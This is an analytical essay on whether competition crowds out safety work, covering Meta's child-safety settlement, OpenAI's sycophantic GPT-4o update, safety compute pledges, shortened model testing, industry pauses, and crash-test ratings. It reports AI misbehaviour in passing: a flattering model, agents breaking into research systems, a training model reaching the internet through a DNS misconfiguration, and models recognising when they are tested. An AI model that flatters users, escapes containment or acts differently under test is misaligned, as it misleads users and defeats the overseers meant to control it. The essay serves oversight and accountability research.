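Testimony in the states' child safety trial in California is the most relevant to AI, because it concerned measurement. Arturo Béjar, a former Facebook engineering director, had worked on internal surveys that asked users how often they encountered bullying, self-harm and violence. He testified that Meta published estimates of how much content broke its rules but not the survey results, and that this created "a false impression of safety" (Bond, 2026, *Why Meta's settlement could be an 'inflection point'*).

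Both figures could be accurate. Suppose one view in 2,000, or 0.05%, is of a post that breaks the rules on bullying. A teenager who looks at 2,000 posts in a week would have about a 63% chance of seeing at least one that week, if such posts appear at random. A survey would also count cruel messages that break no rule, but it would miss harm that people don't notice or won't admit to.

Meta had therefore measured harm, if imperfectly, which weakens any argument that uses social media to show that safety can't be measured. If Béjar is right, the problem was that the company had two measures and chose to publish the one that made it look safer. The case supports the critics' third claim, about words and conduct, better than their first.

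The states also questioned Adam Mosseri, who runs Instagram, about "Take a Break", a feature that nudged teenagers to close the app. Meta had promoted it publicly, but the National Law Review's *Meta Settles Multistate Child Safety and Privacy Litigation* cites an internal document showing that 1.8% of teenagers used it. A company can announce a feature like this while losing almost no usage, because few people switch it on.

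In an earlier test, Instagram staff hid the number of likes on posts and found that this did not improve teenagers' experience. In a leaked discussion, executives still expected the press and parents to take a launch as a sign that Instagram cared about its users, and the company later offered the option to hide likes. Redwood Research expects AI developers under outside pressure to offer the same kind of easy reassurance. Outsiders may not choose better measures either, since the attorneys general required Meta in their 2026 settlement to hide likes from minors by default.

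That settlement ended the trial in its second week. Meta denied the allegations and the court made no finding on them, so the deal does not establish what the company knew. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the terms, which include a two-hour daily limit for users under 18 and a block from midnight to 6 a.m. Only a parent can lift either restriction. An independent auditor will have broad access to the company's information, and an injunction forbids misleading statements about safety features.

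The judge approved the settlement within hours, according to NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026), which quotes the Stanford law professor Nora Freeman Engstrom calling the sum "hardly a body blow". Meta made about $16 billion in profit the previous quarter. At that rate, even the full settlement would take about ten days' profit a year. Florida rejected the deal as too small, and about 9,800 personal injury cases against the four largest social media companies were still pending in November, according to Morris's *Meta reportedly paid 2 teens a combined $7 million*.

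### The race with TikTok

None of this shows that competition made Meta less careful. The best evidence on that comes from more than a dozen insiders who told the BBC, for its 2026 documentary *Inside the Rage Machine*, how the industry reacted when TikTok's short videos drew users away from older platforms.

A former Meta engineer said managers told staff to allow more borderline material into people's feeds, including misogyny and conspiracy theories, to help the company compete. The engineer said in the BBC's report, which MyJoyOnline carried, that managers more or less attributed this to a fall in the share price. Matt Motyl, a former senior researcher at Meta, said Instagram launched Reels, its rival to TikTok, in 2020 without adequate safeguards. According to ICTbusiness, internal research suggested that comments on Reels contained more bullying, harassment and hate speech than those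 in Instagram's main feed.

In November 2018 Zuckerberg published a note explaining that people engage more with content the closer it comes to breaking Facebook's rules. He said Facebook would counteract this by showing such content to fewer people. If the engineer is right, Meta gave up part of that policy when a rival gained on it, as Allan Dafoe's account of competitive pressure predicts.

The evidence is still thin. The engineer was repeating what managers had said, and they may have given staff a simpler reason than the real one. Nobody has published a record of how much borderline material Meta showed before and after TikTok's rise. Meta denied that it deliberately amplified harmful content for financial gain.

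In the documentary, a member of TikTok's trust and safety team showed the BBC internal dashboards and said staff had to put several complaints involving politicians ahead of reports of harmful posts featuring children. The employee said the aim was to "maintain a strong relationship" with politicians and avoid regulation or a ban. TikTok called the allegations fabricated. If they are true, the threat of regulation led TikTok to favor politicians over the children that regulation would protect.

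Meta now argues that competition limits what one company can do. In its statement on the settlement, Meta (2026) said that teenagers restricted on one app "simply move to another". Meta has an interest in restrictions on its rivals, but independent figures support the point. Parenting Patch's *Will Meta's $17 Billion Settlement Actually Protect Teens?* describes a study of phone records from 1,803 young Android users, published as a research letter in the medical journal JAMA. Meta's apps took up about a fifth of their time on social media. A two-hour limit on those apps alone would have affected 7.7% of the users, compared with 63.1% if it had covered all five platforms in the study.

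The settlement tries to arrange the kind of mutual promise that can stop a race in Choi and colleagues' theory, with attorneys general to enforce it. Meta will pay about $5.3 billion of the total only if YouTube and TikTok adopt similar limits and make matching payments. If they do, Meta's own limit for teenagers will fall from two hours to one. Neither YouTube nor TikTok had joined by November.

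### Meta's defence and the weight of its documents

Two of Meta's four main replies to its critics are that they rely on a few selected quotations and that the company spends heavily on safety. Zuckerberg told the US Senate in January 2024 that about 40,000 people worked on safety and security at Meta, and that it had spent more than $20 billion on this since 2016, including around $5 billion in the previous year. The $5 billion was a little under 4% of Meta's 2023 revenue.

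A company that cared nothing for safety probably would not spend that much on it. But the spending doesn't show what Facebook does when safety and usage conflict, because removing illegal images doesn't reduce engagement and helps to keep advertisers. Facebook rejected the change tested in the first "bad for the world" experiment, even though it would have cost much less than $5 billion to implement.

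Meta also disputes that its products cause the harm. After the Los Angeles verdict, a spokesperson said that teenage mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app". Zuckerberg testified that existing research had not proved that social media causes mental health problems. Ortutay and Huamani note that some researchers question whether heavy use should be called addiction, and that American psychiatry's standard manual does not list social media addiction as a disorder.

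On politics, Meta can cite experiments that it ran with university researchers around the 2020 election. NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* summarises three in which changes to the algorithm greatly altered what people saw and how much they engaged, but did not noticeably change their political attitudes over three months. These experiments are good evidence against the idea that one adjustment to a feed quickly makes people more extreme, but they provide little evidence about effects that build up over years. Facebook had introduced its emergency measures during the same period, so the feed that the researchers used for comparison differed somewhat from the usual one.

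Uncertainty about whether social media causes harm helps Meta more against the charge that it harmed users than against the charge that it was dishonest. Executives who say that a product is safe while their own staff report problems are misleading people, even if later research finds that the problems were smaller than the staff feared. Scientific doubt would have justified a cautious public statement about what the company had found.

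Finally, Meta says that the people who leak or testify often didn't make the decisions. A spokesperson told Roose and colleagues that their sources had no decision-making authority and that Meta never changes the feed solely because of the effect on time spent. The second statement leaves open that time spent was the main or deciding reason for a change.

Internal documents are strong evidence of what people in a company knew and when. For example, lawyers can use dated records to show that an employee warned that a promise was false before an executive repeated it. Documents can also reveal a motive when they record the reason for a decision at the time. The summary of the first experiment, for instance, gave the fall in sessions as the reason for trying another approach.

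They are much weaker evidence of how often a company chose usage over safety. Suppose lawyers find 20 measures that managers rejected to protect engagement. That would be damning if staff had proposed 25 measures, but far less so if they had proposed 500. The state's lawyers have no reason to look for the other 480. Meta could supply the full count, but it would have a strong incentive to define "approval" loosely.

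The documents also exist only because Meta hired people to look for problems. A company that had never surveyed teenagers would have had no embarrassing surveys to hand over. Narayanan and Kapoor's worry that AI developers benefit from not looking for problems could apply to any industry whose internal research ends up in court. Courts can reduce this incentive by penalising false statements instead of the research that exposes them, and by making companies share data with outsiders. The states' settlement does some of this by requiring Meta to fund an independent research foundation and give it data from users who consent.

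### How far AI developers resemble Meta

Among AI products, chatbots for the public most closely resemble social media. Their developers can count users, conversations and subscriptions every day, but may never learn that an answer reinforced a user's delusion or led someone to stop taking a medicine. An A/B test can show within days that people like a more flattering model, as OpenAI found with a GPT-4o update that it withdrew in 2025. The harm from flattery, like the benefit of fewer notifications, may take a year to appear. Developers could run longer tests and survey their users about harm, and Meta's history suggests that outsiders should ask to see those surveys as well as the violation rates.

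AI developers make money differently. Meta sells advertising, so it gains from each extra minute a teenager spends on Instagram. A chatbot subscriber who pays $20 a month brings in the same revenue whether they ask ten questions or 10,000, and the 10,000 take far more computing. A subscription company still wants people to renew, which may tempt it to make a model pleasant instead of honest, but it has no direct reason to keep them using the chatbot for longer.

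The comparison with social media is even weaker when AI companies sell to businesses. Many business customers pay by the amount of text a model processes, so heavier use brings in more money. But they see the bill, can compare it with the work they got, and may employ people to test the product before they buy. Anthropic's largest customers could demand changes in a way that teenagers using Instagram could not. As in Tsoy's theory, though, customers press only for fixes to errors that cost them money, so this pressure would not have protected Hugging Face from OpenAI's agents.

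AI's harms also differ from social media's, in ways that make developers easier to hold accountable for some harms and harder for others. A teenager's depression has many possible causes, so Meta can dispute its part in any one case for years. An AI agent that breaks into a company's computers leaves logs, and OpenAI and Anthropic didn't deny that their models were responsible. But Meta could pay for all the harm that courts have so far blamed on it, whereas bankruptcy would limit what an AI developer paid for a catastrophe. People also had nearly two decades to notice what social media was doing to them before the first of these verdicts, and an AI catastrophe wouldn't allow that much time.

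The difference in business models may not last. In early 2026, OpenAI began showing adverts to some American users of ChatGPT, mainly those who don't pay. An extra minute of conversation with those users now has commercial value to OpenAI, much as an extra minute on Instagram does to Meta.

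## What AI developers promised and what they did

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. By the weekend it was clear that the updated model flattered users. It agreed with them too readily, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on Sunday and began restoring the old version on Monday. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update came to be released. It is a close counterpart to the leaked results of Facebook's "bad for the world" experiments, except that OpenAI published it voluntarily.

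OpenAI trains its chat models partly by scoring their answers on several qualities, such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The April update added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes reward agreement, and OpenAI believes that the new score, along with other changes, weakened the main score's influence, which had limited flattery. As a hypothetical example, suppose an honest answer gets 0.8 on the main score and 0.5 from users, while a flattering answer gets 0.6 and 0.9. Training favours the honest answer if only the main score counts, but it favours the flattering one once users' ratings make up more than a third of the total.

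Before launching the update, OpenAI ran automated tests, checked for dangerous uses, had experienced staff talk to the model, and A/B tested it with a small group of users. The automated results generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the new version. Some of the staff said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were mostly worried about tone and style. None of the tests measured flattery, so OpenAI had no data on it to weigh against the favourable results. It released the update and later called that decision "the wrong call".

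The episode is good evidence that a company focuses on what it measures. OpenAI already had a written rule discouraging flattery, and its researchers were studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but neither had led to a test that could stop a launch. OpenAI used even its tests for deception and invented facts mainly to track progress. The evidence about competition is weaker, because OpenAI mentions no rival or deadline in its account. User feedback also helped expose the fault within three days, as people who trust the market would expect.

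In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Short experiments on social media have the same weakness.

OpenAI then promised to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if the A/B tests looked good and its only evidence of a problem was a proxy measurement or a tester's opinion. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, partly because of deception, was consistent with that promise. But tests had detected the deception, so the decision doesn't show what OpenAI would do if every test result looked good and a few experienced people were uneasy. Anthropic faced a similar choice with Mythos 5 and picked the more usable version.

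### Computing power

Promises about computing power should be easier to check, because a company knows how much it has and who uses it. In July 2023 OpenAI promised that over four years it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to working out how to control AI much more intelligent than people. It set up a team called Superalignment to do the work.

Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI never kept the promise. Its unnamed sources said that executives refused the team's requests for computing power, that Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. The team did publish experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one source said the shortage limited its work on more ambitious ideas. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, resigned in May 2024 and wrote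 that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products."

Fortune's sources may have known only one side of a dispute over resources, and neither McGrew nor Murati responded to the magazine's questions. We also can't tell from a refused request how much computing other safety work at OpenAI received. Figures for how much computing the team actually used would resolve most of this uncertainty.

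The pledge was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had in mid-2023, and that amount stayed fixed while the company grew. If OpenAI's computing power tripled every year, the pledged amount would be less than 1% of the total by mid-2026.

In September 2026 OpenAI told MIT Technology Review that it had moved 5–10% of its computing to safety. If its computing supply tripled each year, 5% of the 2026 supply would be almost seven times as much computing as the 20% of its 2023 supply that it had promised, despite being a smaller percentage.

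The newer figure is hard to interpret for other reasons. It describes a shift, so its meaning depends on how much computing power safety work had before and how long the change will last. It also depends on what OpenAI counts as safety. Monitoring agents takes a lot of computing power and may well prevent harm, but a company that put the whole 5–10% into monitoring would learn little about how to align its next model. Anthropic's figure of about 6% for one week in July has the same problem.

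### People and papers

OpenAI has repeatedly broken up teams whose work included safety. It dissolved the Superalignment team in 2024. That September it apparently formed a mission alignment team, which it disbanded in February 2026, according to *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (Ropek, 2026). The team's members moved to other roles and its leader became "chief futurist". Later in 2026, ahead of an expected share listing, OpenAI split up the group that assessed catastrophic risks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*.

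None of this proves that fewer people worked on safety afterwards. Some safety work may go better inside the teams that train models, because those teams can act on problems during training. But researchers who join a product team may lose their protection from rewards for speed, which they should have according to Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory. They may also lose a leader who can argue for the computing power they need.

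*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in recent months Anthropic had reassigned dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, with no end date. Most came from the teams that train and run its models. More than 100 others, including several senior leaders, were to follow. The moves probably slow model-building, although how much depends on how many people stayed behind. Some of the work makes Anthropic's models harder to steal, which protects the company's property as well as the public.

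Headcounts also leave out a growing part of the work. By mid-August, AI agents in OpenAI's research organisation were doing 3.1 workdays of labour for every human workday, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Counting only people would therefore leave out about three quarters of the work. A safety team with plenty of staff but little computing power might get less done than a smaller team that can run more agents.

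Outsiders can count published research. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), by Ilan Strauss and colleagues, classed 1,178 of 9,439 generative AI papers from leading companies and universities (12.5%) as work on safety and reliability. It found that companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release. Problems that appear once people are using a model, such as persuasive or addictive features, got less attention, and GPT-4o's flattery was a problem of this kind.

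The 12.5% is a share of papers, so it doesn't measure the share of effort that companies put into safety. The sample includes universities, and a short paper counts as much as a year-long project. The count also omits companies' unpublished work. Companies have commercial reasons to hide their capability research and reputational reasons to publish their safety research, so the count could easily overstate how much of their work concerns safety.

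### Days instead of months

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups days to test its latest models, compared with months for earlier ones. GPT-4 was tested for about six months before its release in 2023, and one tester said some dangerous capabilities came to light only after two months. The newspaper's sources blamed the shorter testing on pressure to release models quickly and stay ahead of competitors. In July 2026 Axios reported that outside testers were getting days instead of the weeks or months they once had. Apollo Research had three days to test GPT-6 Astra.

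These reports are some of the better evidence that competition reduces safety work, because they describe the same activity before and after the race intensified. But the number of days is only a proxy for how thorough the testing is. OpenAI said automation had made its tests more efficient, and a computer can now run in an afternoon tests that may once have taken people weeks. For random tests of the kind the rule of three describes, only the number of trials matters. Developers also release models more often than they did in 2023, so each model may differ less from the one before.

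Automation is less useful when testers have to work out what to look for. It takes time to build a new kind of exercise, investigate an odd result, or find out whether a model has recognised a test. Before the break-ins of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had run many tests but not the ones that would have revealed the danger. Shorter deadlines probably harm this exploratory work most, and skipping it doesn't lower any existing score.

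### A promise that gave way to competition

In 2023 Anthropic promised not to release models unless it could ensure in advance that its safeguards were adequate. It dropped that promise in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments didn't make sense while competitors were pressing ahead.

Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop and careless ones continue, the careless ones will build the most powerful systems. This may be correct, but Anthropic already had rivals when it made the promise, and it must have expected that keeping the promise could put it at a disadvantage. The promise would have been most valuable in the situation that led the company to withdraw it.

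TIME also reported that testing was harder than Anthropic had expected. The company could not rule out that its models would help someone carry out a biological attack, but it also lacked strong evidence that they would. A rule that stops a release when a model passes a threshold is hard to apply if nobody can tell where the threshold is. Pressure from competitors and the difficulty of measuring safety therefore both contributed to this decision, which makes it the closest match to the critics' full argument.

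Anthropic's safeguards now depend more on its leaders' judgement at the time, and outsiders have lost a standard they could hold the company to. But this does not show that Anthropic stopped caring about safeguards or did less work on them. The case is also a poor example of a company saying one thing and doing another, because Anthropic changed the promise openly.

### What the pauses stopped

Both companies slowed some of their work later that year. The table lists the main decisions with a public date.

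| Date in 2026 | What the company did | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| 20 July | OpenAI shut down a service used for training, then restored it with restrictions | Agents had compromised its research systems |
| 7 August | OpenAI restricted work on Astra to more secure systems | It could not rule out "critical" hacking ability |
| 20 September | OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days | A model in training had reached the internet |
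| 28 September (reported) | OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | The model fell short in alignment tests |
| 30 November (announced) | Anthropic postponed its next main training run by at least six weeks | It wanted better security and alignment first |

After the July shutdown, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It wrote in August that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI gave priority to safety and alignment research when it moved work to the more secure systems.

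OpenAI kept a promise when it slowed down in August. Its Preparedness Framework required it to slow development until it had the right safeguards, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported. But the company began a limited release of GPT-6 Astra within about a month.

According to IT之家, the September halt came after a research model got past the isolation that OpenAI had strengthened after July. The model exploited a misconfiguration in DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses, and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI has also built a "control room" that can stop a research workload's further output within 35 seconds.

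Anthropic was slower to act. In mid-August it saw no need to pause, according to *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). By 2 September it had paused some training as part of temporary changes to its pace. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit working on AI standards, told Fortune (2026) that this was "a good first step". He wanted outsiders to be able to predict and verify such slowdowns, and serious preventative controls still seemed to him to be missing.

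A company can pause one project without slowing down overall. OpenAI reported that in the week after the August restrictions, the computing allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%. The increase offset about 85% of the fall. Those percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the computing in question, and that the total fell by only about 2%.

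If the restriction was meant to keep a model with dangerous hacking skills off poorly secured systems, it may still have worked, but it did little to slow OpenAI's research as a whole. The company's researchers ran more experiments per person in August than in any month since tracking began in January 2025, though OpenAI notes that it also had more computing power than before. The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* points out that the restriction had this effect inside a company that wanted it to work.

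The July shutdown was more disruptive. Computing for reinforcement learning dropped sharply while teams rebuilt their systems, and much of the computing that Astra-class models did use over the next two and a half weeks went to testing the new protections. A pause therefore shows more about a company's priorities if the staff and computers it frees can't move to the next project.

Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was also costly because OpenAI had already paid to train it. On the day the news broke, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

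By November OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to use by staff, and another before public release. It said it relied mainly on containment and monitoring during training, because it couldn't yet count on alignment to prevent harm then. It also had teams of its strongest models try to break out of the training environment. This is probably more work than a company would do only to look careful. But OpenAI sets the standard for passing a review, and can still relax its requirements after a rival's release.

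### A delay that investors seemed to like

Dario Amodei announced Anthropic's delay on 30 November, in the second part of his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He said the company would use the time to make its next model harder to steal and better aligned, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. Anthropic had also paused general releases of new frontier models until it became better at detecting misuse, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

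Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Losing six weeks would halve a three-month lead. Google had released four new frontier models since mid-October, so Anthropic was slowing down while at least one large rival was not. Under the simplest version of the crowding-out claim, a company would not do this.

Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened, whereas that version also predicts that investors will punish a developer for slowing down. For a company worth $1 trillion, a 7% rise would add $70 billion, about nine times Anthropic's revenue over six weeks at its third-quarter rate.

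But one morning's share price is weak evidence of what investors think about safety. Over the weekend, rumours had spread in the industry that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption with AI. The company hadn't confirmed them, and some experts thought they were exaggerated, but some investors may have bought shares because of them. Others may have taken the delay as a sign that Anthropic felt comfortably ahead.

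Investors may also have liked the legislation Amodei proposed in the same essay, if they expected it to protect their investment from competition. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, complained that incumbents would be able to write rules aimed at developers with "armies of lawyers" and shut others out.

Amodei evidently thought the delay would use up a good part of Anthropic's lead. The delay doesn't look like much of a sacrifice now, because it raised the company's value. But his expectation is a better guide to his priorities than the market's response, which he couldn't have known in advance.

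### Why the developers slowed down

One explanation is that their leaders put safety first when it matters. In a passage quoted in thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had often "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. But thezvi thinks Anthropic only sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, and that circumstances sometimes leave it little choice.

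The best evidence for this explanation comes from decisions made before the incidents of 2026. In a talk at the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei said that Anthropic had held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months because it was unsure the model was safe. That delay was four times as long as the one Anthropic announced in November, and the company had no other product to sell then.

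OpenAI has also delayed models without publicizing it. Zico Kolter, who chairs the board's safety committee, testified in the lawsuit between Elon Musk and Sam Altman that the committee had twice formally requested a delay. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, called this limited evidence that the company's nonprofit was trying to do its job. This evidence is more persuasive than a press release because it was given in testimony and a critic of the company accepted it. But the requests came from a committee that must consider only the mission on such questions, so they are weaker evidence of what OpenAI's managers would have done alone.

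Another explanation is that the incidents made the danger impossible to ignore. This fits OpenAI's pauses well, since each followed a security breach or a worrying test result. Until July, OpenAI had mainly monitored the work it considered riskiest, and had not covered all training that used tools. Amodei's position also hardened partly because of the attack on Hugging Face, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. He had also come to believe that AI was starting to speed up its own development.

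If this explanation is right, developers will make real sacrifices once they have seen a problem, which is more than Meta did in some of the cases that reached court. This is less reassuring for catastrophes, because the first clear sign of a problem may be the disaster itself. The explanation also supports the claim that companies put more effort into risks they can observe, since the same risks existed before July and received less attention.

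Anthropic's November delay is harder to explain this way. Amodei said that it was proactive and that no safety or security incident had triggered it. But Anthropic had disclosed its own models' break-ins only four months earlier, and these may have influenced the decision even if nothing new had gone wrong.

Sceptics prefer a commercial explanation. Amodei published the first part of his essay in September, while Anthropic was preparing to list its shares. Alberto notes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that some readers took it for marketing. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* also points to a tension between the call for slower progress and the planned share sale.

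OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for caution at an equally awkward time. On 6 September he wrote that "extreme caution" was needed and that he expected voluntary slowdowns to become common (The Straits Times, *OpenAI top scientist urges 'extreme caution' with pace of AI*). That same weekend, OpenAI published an account of how AI was speeding up its research (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). It had begun releasing GPT-6 Astra days before. OpenAI argues that faster research need not conflict with greater safety, because automated researchers could also work on alignment, but it concedes that safety may not keep pace.

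Marketing explains the essays better than it explains the delays. A company that wanted only a reputation for caution could have published its essay and started training on schedule. Anthropic had also already listed its shares by 30 November, so the delay came too late to help sell them. But it still had critics to answer, since a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared days before the listing that Anthropic was not a safe AI developer, and more than 100 people had protested outside its headquarters on the day of the listing.

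Sincere concern and self-interest can also lead to the same decision. Amodei writes that when recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few have done so, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. thezvi likes this effect but worries that candidates may praise a practice just to fit in, which would mislead other companies about its importance. If the effect is real, competition for staff rewards some safety work that customers ignore, though it would do little for work that applicants never hear about.

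The difference between what Anthropic does and what it wants everyone to do may be the most informative evidence about competition. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a significantly more powerful model can help to develop the next one. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait on its own, about a sixth to a quarter as long, with an exemption for safety work. The difference may partly reflect caution about an untried rule, but one would also expect it from a company that values safety and fears falling behind.

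### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models, and said that talking to METR was the job.

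Each side could be partly right. OpenAI has legitimate secrets, including details that would help someone steal or attack its models, and a safety researcher can mishandle them like anyone else. But a company can also enforce a reasonable rule more strictly against people who cause it trouble. Outsiders would need to know what the researchers shared, what permission they had, and how OpenAI treated similar breaches by other staff to judge between the accounts.

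The dismissals could affect safety work whichever account is correct. In a letter, the three said they feared that communications about their dismissal had discouraged open disagreement about safety. Much of what the public knows about refused requests for computing power and shortened tests came from people willing to describe what happened inside OpenAI. If the remaining staff become more reluctant to talk to evaluators, outside tests will be less informative, and OpenAI may appear to have fewer problems than it has.

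## Whether outside tests, rules and insurance change what companies do

If outsiders tested AI models, the public would depend less on what a company's employees are willing to say. If the scores were published, customers could compare them, which might also change what companies work on. In the car industry, IIHS, the insurer-funded body that checked Waymo's crash record, has crash-tested new cars and published ratings since 1995.

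### The other side of the car

In 2012 IIHS added a test in which the driver's-side quarter of a car's front hits a rigid barrier at 40 miles per hour. The crash is much like clipping a tree with the front corner, and the impact bypasses most of the structure meant to absorb it. At first about 10% of vehicles earned a good rating and 40% a poor one. By June 2016, according to IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016), 13 manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three quarters of those then earned a good rating.

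That year IIHS ran the same test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs, all of which had good ratings on the driver's side. Only the Hyundai Tucson did well enough for a good rating. Three others would have been rated acceptable, two marginal, and the Toyota RAV4 poor. The RAV4's passenger space caved in up to 13 inches further than the driver's space had, and a door came open.

Building for the test does not explain all of the gap. The Buick Encore's structure held up equally well on both sides, and it missed a good rating because the dummy's head slid between two airbags. But four of the seven vehicles had much weaker structures on the passenger's side, and two of those looked symmetrical even with their bumper covers off. IIHS had encouraged manufacturers to start with the driver's side if that meant improving more vehicles quickly, since many cars carry only a driver.

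IIHS also ran its older test, in which 40% of the car's front hits the barrier, on the passenger's side of the RAV4, and the car did well. Testers in countries that drive on the left run that test on the same side, but only IIHS ran the narrower one. Toyota had therefore left the passenger's side weak in the narrower crash, which nobody had been testing on that side, even though it had made that side strong in the wider one.

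IIHS began rating the passenger's side in 2017 and required at least an acceptable result for its top award. Ten of the first 13 midsize cars earned a good rating (IIHS, *Ten out of 13 midsize cars earn good ratings*, 2017). Five of seven small SUVs, a class that had done badly in 2016, were soon rated good too (FenderBender, *IIHS Rates Five Small SUVs 'Good' After Crash Tests*, 2018). Some manufacturers had apparently started work when IIHS said it was considering a rating. Others were slower, and Subaru's Forester kept its marginal result through the 2018 model year. By 2023 almost every vehicle IIHS tested was rated good on both sides.

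Much the same thing happened with rear-seat protection. IIHS's *New crash test spotlights lagging protection for rear passengers* (2022) describes 15 small SUVs that all had good ratings in the older test. When IIHS also scored injuries to a dummy seated behind the driver, two of the SUVs rated good and nine rated poor. IIHS now requires rear-seat protection for both its awards. Even so, 63 vehicles had qualified when IIHS announced the 2026 winners, compared with 48 at the same point a year before. The higher award also requires better systems for avoiding pedestrians, so car buyers who look for it also pay to protect people outside the car.

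IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023) examined whether better ratings save lives by comparing driver's-side ratings with deaths in frontal crashes from 2012 to 2020, adjusting for vehicle type and weight and for who was driving. Drivers of good-rated vehicles were 12% less likely to die than drivers of poor-rated ones. Drivers of acceptable-rated vehicles were 11% less likely to die, so moving from acceptable to good added almost no measurable benefit. The effect is probably larger in the type of crash the test imitates, but the official databases don't identify those crashes.

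Public scores change what companies do, but companies improve what is scored, so testers have to keep looking for what their tests leave out. IIHS could use accident records to decide what to test next. It introduced the 2012 test after finding that front-corner crashes accounted for about a quarter of the frontal crashes that killed or seriously injured drivers of well-rated cars. AI testers learned in a similar way from the break-ins of 2026, but they have no such records for catastrophes.

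A crash-tested car also can't detect that it is being tested. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars recognised official emissions tests and cut pollution only while they lasted. AI models are closer to the diesel cars, but they can recognise a test without anyone programming them to do so.

### Report cards for AI developers

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose fourth edition came out in July, is the nearest thing to a crash rating for AI companies. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, and the institute averaged the grades. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company got more than a D+ in existential safety, which includes plans for controlling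 highly advanced AI.

The grades describe companies' practices more than their models' behaviour. Of the 37 indicators, four are results from safety benchmarks and one covers major incidents. Most of the rest cover practices such as how a company tests its models, whether it protects whistleblowers and what it publishes. Grading practices instead is reasonable, because benchmark scores are such weak evidence of harm. But one indicator rewards companies for cooperating with the institute by answering its survey, and another rewards them for agreeing with it by endorsing a 2025 statement on superintelligence that it organised.

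Companies have responded a little. Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, reports that five leading companies answered the survey for the first time in the previous edition, and five answered it again in 2026. Meta, which had a more detailed safety framework, rose from a D to a D+ and from sixth place to fourth. But four of the eight companies in both editions got lower grades. More seriously, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development.

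Neither change is strong evidence of how much the Index influences companies. Approaching legal deadlines in Europe and the United States gave Meta another reason to improve its framework. The institute had added two indicators, on incidents and military use, so some grades may have fallen without any change in conduct.

Carmakers can act on a crash rating more easily than an AI company can act on a C+ from the Index, because engineers can see which part of the car failed, strengthen it and expect a better result. The Index gives each company recommendations, but the experts choose their own weights and the institute keeps each expert's grades confidential, so a company can't work out how much a particular change would raise its grade. Nobody has shown that customers choose a model by its developer's grade.

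### Laws about documents and laws about results

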